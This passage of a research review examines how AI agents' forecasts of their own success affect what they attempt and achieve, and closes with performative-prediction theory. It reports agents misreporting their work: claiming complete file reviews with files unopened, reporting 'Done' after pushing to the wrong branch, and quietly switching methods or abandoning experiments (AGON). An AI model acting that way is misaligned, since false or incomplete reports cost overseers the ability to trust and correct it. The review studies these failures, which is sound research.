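Barkan and colleagues gave models a similar choice about coding contracts, each with a dollar to win or lose. A model received nine contracts in a row. For each one, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined, without any hidden reasoning. If it accepted, it wrote the code and saw whether the code passed the tests. The earlier contracts and results stayed in its prompt, so it could learn from them.

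Half the contracts were for solvable tasks, meaning Python problems that all of the original models had solved, and half were for problems that none of them had solved. Each model faced all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks across nine contracts, once each. A model would earn nothing on average by accepting every contract or by declining every contract, and 50 cents per contract by choosing perfectly.

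An agent with a chance of success p has an expected profit of 2p − 1 dollars on a contract, so to maximize expected profit it should accept whenever p is above 50%. The models' threshold was somewhat higher, which is a sign of risk aversion. Their decisions were otherwise fairly consistent, since the forecast cutoff that best separated accepted from declined contracts at each level of accumulated profit correctly predicted nearly all of them.

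The forecasts were too high, so these consistent choices were often bad. If a model forecasts a 75% chance of success, its expected gain according to that forecast is 50 cents. If its true chance is 45%, it loses 10 cents on average. All the models kept forecasting success more than half the time, even though they could not complete half of the tasks they received.

Some models learned to decline more often. Over the nine contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat and its acceptance rate much more. By the fifth contract, it accepted about half of the contracts it was offered, the ideal share, and its profit rose. GPT 4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5's ability to rank the tasks did not improve, while GPT 4.1's improved slightly.

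Sonnet could make more money without getting better at ranking contracts because it had been accepting too many doubtful ones. Suppose an agent accepts 90 of 100 contracts and succeeds at 48, for a profit of $6. If it accepts only the 50 it rates highest and succeeds at 35, it gives up 13 successes but avoids 27 failures, and its profit rises to $20. Outside an experiment, there would be no way to identify those 13 contracts, because the agent would not have attempted them.

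This experiment does not show that the forecasts caused the decisions. The model gave both in one reply, with the forecast first. The written number may have influenced the choice, or both may have come from the same earlier judgment. The prompt also told models to treat failed contracts as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful. Sonnet 3.5 may have accepted fewer contracts because of that instruction, without expecting to fail much more often. That would explain why its acceptance rate fell more than its forecasts did, a gap the researchers attributed to risk aversion.

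### Stopping partway through

An agent that has accepted a task can still abandon it. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, tested this with four older open models in simulated environments, using two methods. They either told the agent that it could exit, or had a second call to the same model decide after every step whether the run should end. The table shows success rates and average numbers of steps on 134 household tasks:

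| Model | No early exit | Agent may exit | Second call decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1%, 33.4 steps | 14.2%, 15.9 steps | 20.9%, 9.6 steps |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1%, 19.0 steps | 61.2%, 13.8 steps | 70.2%, 13.4 steps |
| Mistral 7B | 20.9%, 34.8 steps | 14.9%, 23.9 steps | 11.2%, 24.9 steps |
| Mistral 24B | 58.2%, 25.9 steps | 31.3%, 17.4 steps | 57.5%, 20.5 steps |

Mistral 24B lost nearly half of its successes when it could choose to exit by itself. Lu and colleagues call the loss of performance minor, but that is fair only for some combinations, such as the same model with the second call.

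Either too little or too much confidence could have caused these exits. The exit instruction also covered tasks that were already complete, so an agent could leave because it wrongly believed it had finished. The experiment did not record what the agents expected, so its results cannot separate the two causes.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models directly whether they could still finish a task within budget. They recorded complete runs by five models, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7, on puzzles, web searches, software bugs and warehouse management. They then replayed each run and, after every turn, asked the same model either to estimate how much more of its budget it would need or to declare that it could no longer finish. Stopping each run the first time the model declared this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but would have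 lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most but also wrongly gave up most often, at 6.6% of the points checked in successful runs, compared with 2.2% for Opus 4.7. A run has many such points and one wrong verdict ends it, so the share of successful runs lost can be higher than these rates. The models also tended to recognize failure late. In failed runs, they still called the task possible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget.

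### Systems trained to stop failing runs

Other researchers have trained separate monitors on completed runs to predict failure. If a monitor stops a run for good, the run cannot succeed, so the forecast of failure always comes true. The monitor's record looks perfect on the runs it stopped, and researchers can find its mistakes only by letting some of the runs it flags finish.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained simple classifiers on the agent's own activations to predict, after each of the first six rounds, whether the episode would fail. They did this for three small models in a crafting game and a shopping task. An episode had to pass all six checks to continue. Two checks that each pass 98% of the eventual successes may together pass only 96%, so the researchers set the thresholds jointly to keep a chosen share of those successes across all six checks.

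The activations predicted failure from the first round, when the agents' visible behavior predicted it barely better than chance, but the agents continued. An agent can apparently have information about its likely failure without acting on it, although the classifier may have detected the difficulty of the task rather than anything like confidence.

Two other monitors read only the text of a coding agent's recent steps. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, used a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters and tested it on four agents. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, combined five models of about 7 billion parameters, which checked a run at its fifth step and every third step after that. The table compares what these systems saved with the share of eventual successes they lost:

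| System and test | Saving | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, three small agents | 25–60% of tokens | 10% (target) |
| Ruan and colleagues, stricter setting | 14–45% of tokens | 5% (target) |
| Wang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 15–20% of tokens | 5% (target) |
| Liang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified | 4.5% of cost per solved task | 1.0% |
| Liang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Pro | 24% of cost per solved task | 27.8% |

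Liang and colleagues chose a threshold meant to stop 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified it stopped fewer of them, but it also stopped only 5% of the runs that would have failed. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the same threshold stopped more than a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, because successful runs take longer there and the monitor has more chances to stop one. With the monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna solved about 104 of the 213 tasks instead of 144, although each solved task cost 24% less. As with Gemma's answers, the ratio improved while the number of successes fell.

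A monitor lowers the cost per solved task only if it reduces total spending, including its own cost, by a larger share than it reduces successes. On SWE-bench Verified, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor would have cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 spent running all the tasks to the end.

Stopping a run that would have succeeded doesn't have to lower the overall success rate if the agent can try again. Wang and colleagues loosened their threshold until it was expected to stop 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, then restarted every stopped run. When the agent started over from scratch, the overall success rate was 66.8%, almost the same as the 66.6% without any stopping. When the agent could also see the abandoned edits and choose whether to use them, the rate was 71.8%.

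Researchers disagree about how early such decisions should come. *Last Step Matters* (2026) argues that early uncertainty cannot predict failure on long tasks. It compares intervening during a run with waiting until the end and starting again if the agent's final confidence is below 90%. With a similar number of steps, waiting gave higher accuracy for both models tested on all three benchmarks.

Part of the disagreement may be about what early forecasts predict. The small agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* learned to predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Such a forecast is useful for declining hard tasks, but it gives little reason to expect that restarting the same task would go better.

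### When doubt leads to more work

Low confidence can also keep an agent going. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes runs in which a language-model critic interrupted an agent built on Qwen-3-8B. Asked when a certain variety show was created, the agent immediately gave the correct year, 1974. After three interruptions, it searched at length and settled on 2004. In one set of runs, interruptions turned 11 successes into failures and 7 failures into successes.

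This experiment tested an agent while it worked, and the interruptions did change its results. But the harm may have had little to do with confidence, because a critic not only adds doubt but also breaks up the agent's work and gives it new text to read. In another run, a single interruption led the agent to output a line of code where it should have given an answer.

Saxena and Upadhyay isolated confidence more cleanly by changing only one sentence in the model's reasoning. Here too, doubt led to more work, measured in tool calls. The effect was largest in two big models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, where replacing the confident sentence with the doubtful one raised tool use by 53 to 70 percentage points. Cutting the reasoning at the same place without adding a sentence made almost no difference in the smaller models.

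The inserted sentence changed the models' choices in ways that had little to do with their abilities. Only 42% of the changes in the smaller models were appropriate, meaning that a model switched to calling the tool on a question it got wrong alone, or to answering alone when it could. Changing the same number of choices at random would have been appropriate about 40% of the time. Misplaced confidence can therefore change what a model attempts, which a self-fulfilling forecast requires. But the questions were short, and the researchers recorded only one choice on each. No one appears to have run a comparable test on agents, which would change only an agent's confidence at the start of a long task and count how often it declined, gave up or finished.

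## Does confidence change how well an agent does the task?

There is little evidence that confidence by itself changes how well an agent does a task it has already started. In the closest test so far, researchers trained small language models to react to everyday events as if the models were incapable. These models answered factual questions about as accurately as models with the opposite training, but they were more likely to stop after being told their answer was wrong. Confidence may therefore affect how long a model persists more than how good its answers are. Agents on longer tasks do abandon work early and skip checks, but confidence is only one of several possible reasons.

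### How confidence could affect the work

Confidence could change an agent's work in at least four ways, and each makes a different prediction:

| Mechanism | What we should see | Strength of influence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries less hard when a task looks hopeless | Low forecasts lead to fewer attempts and shorter runs | α above zero, mostly at low forecasts |
| The agent delivers a smaller job when the full one looks too long | High time estimates lead to missing parts | α above zero, if success requires the full job |
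| The agent skips checks when success looks certain | High forecasts lead to fewer tests and more uncaught mistakes | α below zero, mostly at high forecasts |
| The model continues a text that describes it as able or unable | Such descriptions change accuracy even when there is nothing to retry or check | α above zero at any forecast |

An agent that expects a 40-file conversion to take all day may convert ten files and call the rest follow-up work. It then fails the task if the user's tests cover all 40.

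Short questions help separate these mechanisms because a model that must answer at once cannot retry, shrink the job or skip a test. If a description of its ability still changes its accuracy, the model is probably continuing the prompt in a way that fits the description. Most experiments use short questions, so they test this last mechanism fairly well but hardly test the other three.

### Encouragement and criticism

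In *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) added a sentence of encouragement, provocation or criticism to the prompts of GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna. Examples were "Your correct answer is much appreciated!" for encouragement, "Show me the right answer." for provocation and "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes." for criticism. They used six sentences of each kind and 23 tasks, nine of them from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning problems.

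The researchers also measured GPT-3.5's self-efficacy, the psychologists' term for a belief that one can do a task. Encouragement raised it and criticism lowered it. Yet all three kinds of sentence, including criticism, raised GPT-3.5's average on BIG-Bench Hard. If confidence drove performance, criticism should have lowered accuracy.

Much of that gain comes from one task, in which the model must track seven objects through a series of swaps. GPT-3.5 scored 20.4% on it with the original prompt, and 33.4%, 41.0% and 36.3% with encouragement, provocation and criticism. The table shows average accuracy with and without this task:

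| Model and tasks | Original prompt | Encouraging | Provocative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all nine | 56.6% | 60.0% | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| GPT-3.5, without tracking | 61.1% | 63.3% | 60.6% | 61.3% |
| LLaMA 2, all nine | 23.6% | 26.3% | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| LLaMA 2, without tracking | 26.3% | 27.8% | 28.7% | 28.1% |
| Vicuna, all nine | 22.7% | 24.9% | 24.2% | 24.6% |
| Vicuna, without tracking | 24.2% | 26.4% | 25.8% | 26.3% |

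When the tracking task is excluded from the averages, only encouragement still improves GPT-3.5's accuracy, by about two points. This fits a confidence effect somewhat better than the full averages do, although criticism still lowered self-efficacy without lowering accuracy. All three kinds of sentence helped LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, and criticism helped Vicuna almost as much as encouragement did.

Some of these gains probably have nothing to do with tone. With the original prompt, LLaMA 2 scored 2.4% on the tracking task, far below the 14% expected from guessing randomly among seven options, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. With any of the extra sentences, it scored between 11.6% and 14.5%, about the same as guessing. The sentences may just have made it more likely to pick an option. Adding a neutral sentence of similar length would have tested this, but Chen and colleagues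 used only the original prompt as a baseline.

The best evidence that confidence affects performance comes from individual sentences. Three of the 18 clearly lowered GPT-3.5's self-efficacy, and two of those were also among the three sentences with which it performed worst. But a sentence can lower both self-efficacy and performance without one causing the other. GPT-3.5 sometimes responded to criticism by analyzing a problem without giving a final answer, which counts as a failure however confident the model is.

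### Models that act incapable

The experiment with "incapable" models in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* trained the models instead of changing the prompt. The researchers had GPT-4o write 343 short reactions to everyday situations as if it believed it was incapable, and 343 to the same situations as if it believed it was capable. They then trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B on each set. None of the training examples contained factual questions or forecasts.

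When the models had to answer factual questions, the incapable and capable versions differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and neither was consistently better. When they could say "I don't know", the incapable versions did so more often, even on questions that both versions could answer. After being told that an answer was wrong, the incapable versions were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop instead of trying again.

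Learning to write like an incapable person did not make these models answer like one, which counts against the idea that a model simply performs as it is described. The early stopping supports the idea that low confidence reduces effort. Stopping early would lower success only when another try would have produced the right answer, so the effect on success may be smaller than 9 to 14 points.

The training may also have instilled a general negativity beyond low confidence, which could explain part of the reduced effort. When the researchers trained other copies to believe they were worthless or unlovable, stated confidence and giving up on hard problems depended on whether a belief was negative, not on whether it concerned ability.

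In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) told models to answer difficult academic questions as experts, laypeople, young children or toddlers. The low-knowledge roles often reduced accuracy, and the expert roles did not reliably improve it. According to Wharton's summary of the study, *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, the toddler role consistently lowered accuracy, while the effect of the layperson role varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes declined to answer, saying it was unqualified, although it had the knowledge.

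A model told to act as a toddler may answer badly because it is following instructions, not because it expects to fail, so these results are weak evidence about confidence. Assigning a high-ability role can also hurt performance. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models and found that every version of its expert descriptions lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

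Larger models may also react less to such roles. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026), assigning a personality affected reasoning test results most in a 7-billion-parameter model, while the effect was close to noise in a 14-billion-parameter model. Both models are small by current standards, and the roles described personality, so the result is only weak evidence of how a frontier model would react to a low forecast.

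A record of past failures has a clearer effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the share of wrong answers in a model's earlier turns and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the earlier turns contained, the more errors the model made. Larger models were also affected.

An earlier error can make a model fail even problems it normally solves. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often models solved each problem with and without one of their own earlier errors in the conversation. If errors hurt every problem about equally, the easiest problems would stay the easiest, and the rank correlation between the two sets of success rates would be close to 1. On spatial-reasoning problems, it was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1.

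These models seem to continue the pattern in front of them. But an earlier error also gives a model wrong material to reuse. A low forecast, such as 30%, does not, so it might do much less damage.

### Making a problem look easier

No published experiment appears to have tested whether describing a long task as easy, unsolved or impossible changes how often current agents finish it. The nearest evidence comes from steering, which Kumaran and colleagues used to change whether Gemma answers a question.

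In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) used 500 competition math problems, with difficulty ratings based on human results, to find a direction in a model's activations that runs from easy to hard. They then pushed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along this direction while it worked on other math problems. Pushing it towards "easy" raised accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems, and made the model write less and use more code. Pushing it towards "hard" lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except that the mildest push raised accuracy on hard ones.

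Steering this model towards "easy" raised its accuracy, which looks more like self-fulfilling optimism than carelessness caused by a sense of ease. But without steering, the model sometimes repeated a single word until it reached its length limit. Steering towards "easy" stopped much of this repetition, so part of the gain came from fixing a defect in one very small model.

Difficulty also differs from confidence. The direction reflects how hard people find a problem, and a model can recognize that a problem is hard for people but still expect to solve it. Lugoloobi and Russell found that models' activations predicted difficulty for people (rank correlation up to 0.88) much better than difficulty for language models (up to 0.58).

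### Expecting the work to take too long

An agent might deliver a reduced version of a job because it overestimates how long the full version will take. Current agents do overestimate this. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take, then timed the agents on the same tasks in separate runs with no time limit:

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median actual time |
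|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |

Older agents were worse at estimating how long tasks take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that their estimates before a task were wrong by a factor of five to ten, and that their estimates afterwards were even less accurate. GPT-4o gave an estimate of "30 seconds" for tasks that had taken ten minutes.

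No experiment has shown that these estimates lead agents to do less, but at least one observation suggests they might. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents turn a short topic description into experiments and a paper. When a training run timed out, the coding agent blamed the method for "taking too long" instead of looking for a bug, and switched to a simpler method without telling the agent in charge of the science. The coding agent made this judgement after an actual delay, so a forecast may have played no part.

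Reduced effort also matters only if more effort would have helped. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work on each task for different lengths of time, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. When told to work for the longest time rather than the shortest, GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times as long, and its score rose on 23% of tasks, stayed the same on 64% and fell on 13%. Each agent ran each task only once per requested time, and some scores fell, so some of the rises were probably luck.

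However, not all of the extra time went to extra effort. In 158 Astra runs with clear transcripts, the agent rechecked earlier work in 74 and slept until the time was up in 14. The average also hides large effects on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. So if a low forecast makes an agent stop early, its score would probably fall on only a few tasks, but by a large amount.

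### Fewer checks after an earlier success

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence that agents check less when they have reason to expect success. The researchers gave six models simple jobs using a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Some agents had already completed a similar job in the same conversation. For half of these agents, the researchers silently changed one detail of the tool, such as renaming the meeting participants field from "attendees" to "guests". The tool accepted the old name without an error but saved the meeting with no participants.

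| Documentation | Success with no earlier job | Success after an earlier job, same tool | Success after an earlier job, changed tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

When the documentation was complete and was the only place that listed the fields, agents without experience searched it in every run, while experienced agents searched it in at most 6% of runs. One model wrote in its reasoning, "I could search docs again, but I already know the format". In 347 of the 348 failures after a change, the agent reported at the end that the job was done.

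Skipping the check did no harm while the tool stayed the same, so an agent that checks less because it is confident lowers its own chance of success only when there is a mistake to catch. The same habit could make α close to zero in a stable environment and clearly negative in a changing one.

But the experiment does not show that confidence caused the skipped checks, because the earlier job also gave the agent a tool call to copy. Two results suggest that copying explains much of the skipping. Telling the agent that the tool had changed barely helped, even though this gave it a good reason to doubt its old method. When the researchers wrote the earlier conversation themselves and included one check, most of the harm disappeared, because agents copied the check along with the call.

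Sun and colleagues describe another case in which an agent did not check its work. After submitting a job that should take five hours, the agent set an alarm for five hours later, but a bug had crashed the job within seconds. This could be overconfidence, but they suggest the agent did not know that faulty jobs usually fail early.

### Abandoned research and unfinished reviews

The research system in *AGON* also gave up too easily. Sun and colleagues report that when a first experiment had a negative result, the agents concluded the idea was infeasible and stopped. A human researcher would first suspect a bug. After several failures, the system sometimes said it was waiting for a human decision when none was needed, and lost a night of computing time. In other cases it called the project ready to write up before key experiments were finished.

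This may be a self-fulfilling forecast of failure, but an agent may also stop because a negative result is real evidence against an idea, because it has learned to finish quickly, or because a long record of failures has filled its context. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give agents the same negative result but different expectations of success. Sun and colleagues observed a system in use and did not make this comparison.

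The agents were sometimes too optimistic as well, announcing a breakthrough after a test of only five episodes. *AGON* is also inconsistent about how serious premature abandonment is. One table lists it as a visible failure that a review by other agents can fix, while another lists it among the failures that the system can neither detect nor fix.

Agents can also stop early and report that they have finished. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, introduced OverclaimBench, a test in which agents review a collection of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. The researchers hid defects in the files and used the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had read even one line found only in that file. Every collection was small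 enough to fit in the models' context. The table covers 1,140 runs by 12 models:

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% | 32% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 13% | 77% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. This does not show that false confidence made them careless, because agents that admitted to gaps missed even more. Finding a defect depended on reading the relevant lines. Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the lines needed to identify them, and 2% when they had not.

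The false claim of a complete review also came at the end, so it cannot have caused the agents to skip reading. An earlier belief that the review was nearly complete might have caused it, but Smyth and colleagues did not ask the agents for their expectations while they worked. The claims may not reflect beliefs, because each agent's context contained the record of what it had opened. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

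False reports are common outside file reviews too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69% of the false claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to a different branch from the one the user had asked about. It may well have believed the job was finished, since everything it tested had worked. To tell a mistaken belief from a careless report, researchers would need the agent's estimate of its success from before it stopped work, and a way to change that estimate without changing the task.

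## When do forecasts and results settle into agreement?

If an agent keeps correcting its forecast to match its latest success rate, the two settle into agreement as long as the forecast influences success weakly enough (α between −1 and 1). With a stronger influence, the forecast may swing back and forth forever, or end up at one of several values depending on where it started. These results come from a theory of predictions about people, such as credit scores, and no one appears to have tested the theory on an agent that forecasts its own success.

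### A forecast that changes its own data

When a model's predictions go wrong, developers usually retrain it on new results and deploy it again. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues asked what happens when the deployed model has influenced those results. In their example, a bank charges more interest to applicants it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default.

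Their central idea is the distribution map, D(θ), which is the distribution of the data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every model. For a single self-forecast, the model is one number p, and D(p) assigns probability f(p) to success. The distribution map is then the response function f in another notation.

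A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about. With the Brier loss, a forecast p has a performative risk of

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term is the penalty for an inaccurate forecast. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecast is accurate, and it is small when success is very likely or very unlikely. A forecaster can therefore lower its risk by fitting the current results better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by pushing the results towards ones that are easier to predict, which they call steering.

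A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this one brings about. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data it brings about itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each point added to the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 75%, which is exactly right. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Its Brier loss is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because the result has become easier to predict, so a forecaster has a reason to be inaccurate.

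### When retraining works

Retraining produces the model that would have done best on the previous round's data. If an agent forecasts p and succeeds at a rate of f(p), the forecast with the lowest Brier loss on those results is f(p), so retraining replaces p with f(p).

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is smooth. Its slope changes by at most β times as much as the data or the parameters do, so a small change in the data cannot abruptly change how the model should adjust.
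- The loss is strongly convex. It curves upwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least γ, so it has one clear minimum that shifting data can move only a limited distance.
- The data are not too sensitive to the model. A change in the parameters moves the distribution by at most ε times as much, and ε is less than γ/β.

In the third condition, the distance between two distributions depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. When all three conditions hold, each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1.

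For a single self-forecast, the slope of the loss (p − Y)² is 2(p − Y), which changes by 2 for each unit change in p or Y, so β is 2. The curvature is also 2, so γ is 2. The distance between two coins is the difference between their chances of success, so ε is |α|. The condition ε < γ/β becomes |α| < 1, which for a self-fulfilling forecast means α < 1.

Suppose that p* is 40% and α is 0.5, and the agent starts with a forecast of 90%:

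| Round | Forecast | Success rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| 2 | 65% | 52.5% | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 52.5% | 46.3% | 6.3 points |
| 4 | 46.3% | 43.1% | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 43.1% | 41.6% | 1.6 points |

Each retraining halves the forecast's distance from 40%, and after six the forecast is within a point of it. If α were 0.9, getting that close would take 38 retrainings. The success rate also falls, from 65% to about 40%, because this agent does worse when its forecast is lower. If α were −0.5, the forecasts would overshoot, going from 90% to 15%, 52.5% and about 34%, but they would still converge to 40%.

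The table assumes that developers know the exact success rate in every round. If they estimated it from 100 tasks per round, the forecast would keep varying randomly around 40%, typically by about 6 points. Using more tasks would reduce this variation but not eliminate it.

Convergence also depends on the choice of loss. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that retraining can fail when any one of the conditions is missing. For example, if developers used the absolute error |p − Y|, which has no curvature between 0 and 1, the best forecast would be 0% for an agent that succeeded less than half the time and 100% for one that succeeded more than half the time. An agent that succeeded 45% of the time after forecasting 100%, and 55% after forecasting 0%, would alternate between those two forecasts forever, although its α is only −0.1. With the Brier loss, the same agent would settle at 50% almost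 immediately. Any strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem, because the best forecast under such a rule equals the success rate.

A real agent's loss is not convex in its billions of parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) showed that retraining can still converge if the data depend on the model's predictions and not directly on its parameters. The loss then needs to be convex only in the predictions, but there must be a stricter limit on how the data may shift. This result suits an agent whose forecast affects its work only through the number it writes down, but not one whose retraining also changes how it works.

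### Decisions that depend on a threshold

A straight response line that stays between 0 and 1 for every forecast cannot have a slope above 1 or below −1. Retraining therefore fails mainly when the response function has a steep stretch or a jump. The earlier agent runs its tests only when its forecast is below 70%, so its success rate drops from 80% to 50% when the forecast reaches that threshold. If its forecast starts at 50%, retraining moves it to 80%, then back to 50%, and it keeps alternating between the two.

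Such jumps occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Actual graduation rates are much higher just below the cutoff than just above it.

Farina and Perdomo's remedy is to retrain on the results of all previous rounds instead of only the latest. For the agent with the 70% threshold, the forecasts become 50%, 80%, 65%, 70%, 65%, 68%, 70%, 67%, 69%, 70%, and stay close to 70% afterward. The agent runs its tests in about two-thirds of the rounds, so its average success rate also approaches 70%. Taken together, the forecasts match the results, although no single forecast is accurate.

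Many common learning methods produce a series of models. Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing among these models at random is performatively stable, however the models affect the data. This means that no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that results from this random choice.

This approach can require many deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), by the same researchers, calls the usual assumed limits on influence "patently false in practice" and gives a much faster method. It repeatedly cuts the range of possible models, so the number of deployments grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. With one forecast to set, this resembles guessing a number by halving the range. The agent succeeds more often than forecast when the forecast is 50% and less often when it is 75%, so developers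 would next try 62.5% and soon close in on 70%.

Finding a single stable model, rather than a mixture of models, can be much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once εβ/γ rises even slightly above 1, the problem is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient method is known. The difficulty comes from having many parameters that affect one another, so it doesn't arise for a single forecast with a continuous response curve. It could arise for a network whose forecasts on thousands of kinds of task all depend on the same weights.

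### Several possible resting points

A steep stretch can also create more than one fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Their response function is

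f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Now let p be an agent's forecast of its own success. Oesterheld and colleagues chose the function only to illustrate a case with three fixed points, and no one has measured a curve like it for an agent.

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, since one of the brackets is zero at each. The table shows how the forecast moves from two starting points on either side of 60%:

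| Retrainings | Starting at 50% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 88.0% |

The first forecast drifts down towards 10% and the second climbs towards 90%, because the curve's slope is 0.4 at the lowest fixed point and 0.64 at the highest, so small errors near either point shrink with each retraining. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so each retraining makes a small error about 22% larger. A forecast of exactly 60% still meets the definition of performatively stable, because retraining on a success rate of 60% returns 60%, but any slight disturbance sends it towards 10% or 90%.

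At the start, the agent's record would reveal almost nothing of this. An agent that forecasts 50% and succeeds 47.6% of the time looks well calibrated. A test on 100 tasks could not detect the gap, because luck alone typically moves the measured success rate by 5 points. Luck can also determine where the agent ends up, since one unusually good or bad round could move a forecast near 60% past the dividing point.

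The two end states also score the same on the usual measures. An agent that always forecasts 10% and succeeds 10% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always forecasts 90% and succeeds 90% of the time. Both have a Brier loss of 0.09, and both have an AUROC of 0.5 because they give every task the same forecast. Yet the second agent completes nine times as many tasks. Choosing between them requires a reason to care about success itself, not just forecast accuracy.

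A curve without jumps can have separate fixed points only if its slope exceeds 1 somewhere between them. So if an agent's α is below 1 at every forecast, its forecasts can settle at only one value, and the starting forecast affects only how long they take to get there.

### Forecasts that are valid under any influence

Perdomo proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always learn to make valid forecasts, however strongly they affect the results, if it may choose among forecasts at random. Forecasts are valid if they match results on average, both overall and within any groups of cases chosen in advance. One method adjusts each forecast using the errors of similar past forecasts. It raises the forecast if they were too low on balance and lowers it if they were too high, until it reaches a value at which the past errors cancel out. The remaining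 error shrinks with the square root of the number of results, so halving it takes four times as many results.

This answers Morgenstern's doubt about whether public forecasts can be correct, but the guarantee is limited when a small change in the forecast makes the success rate jump. The agent with the 70% threshold could forecast 69.9% two-thirds of the time and 70% the rest, and on average it would be almost exactly right. But an engineer who checked the two forecasts separately would find that the agent succeeded 80% of the time after forecasting 69.9% and 50% of the time after forecasting 70%. In such cases, the proof holds only for checks that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

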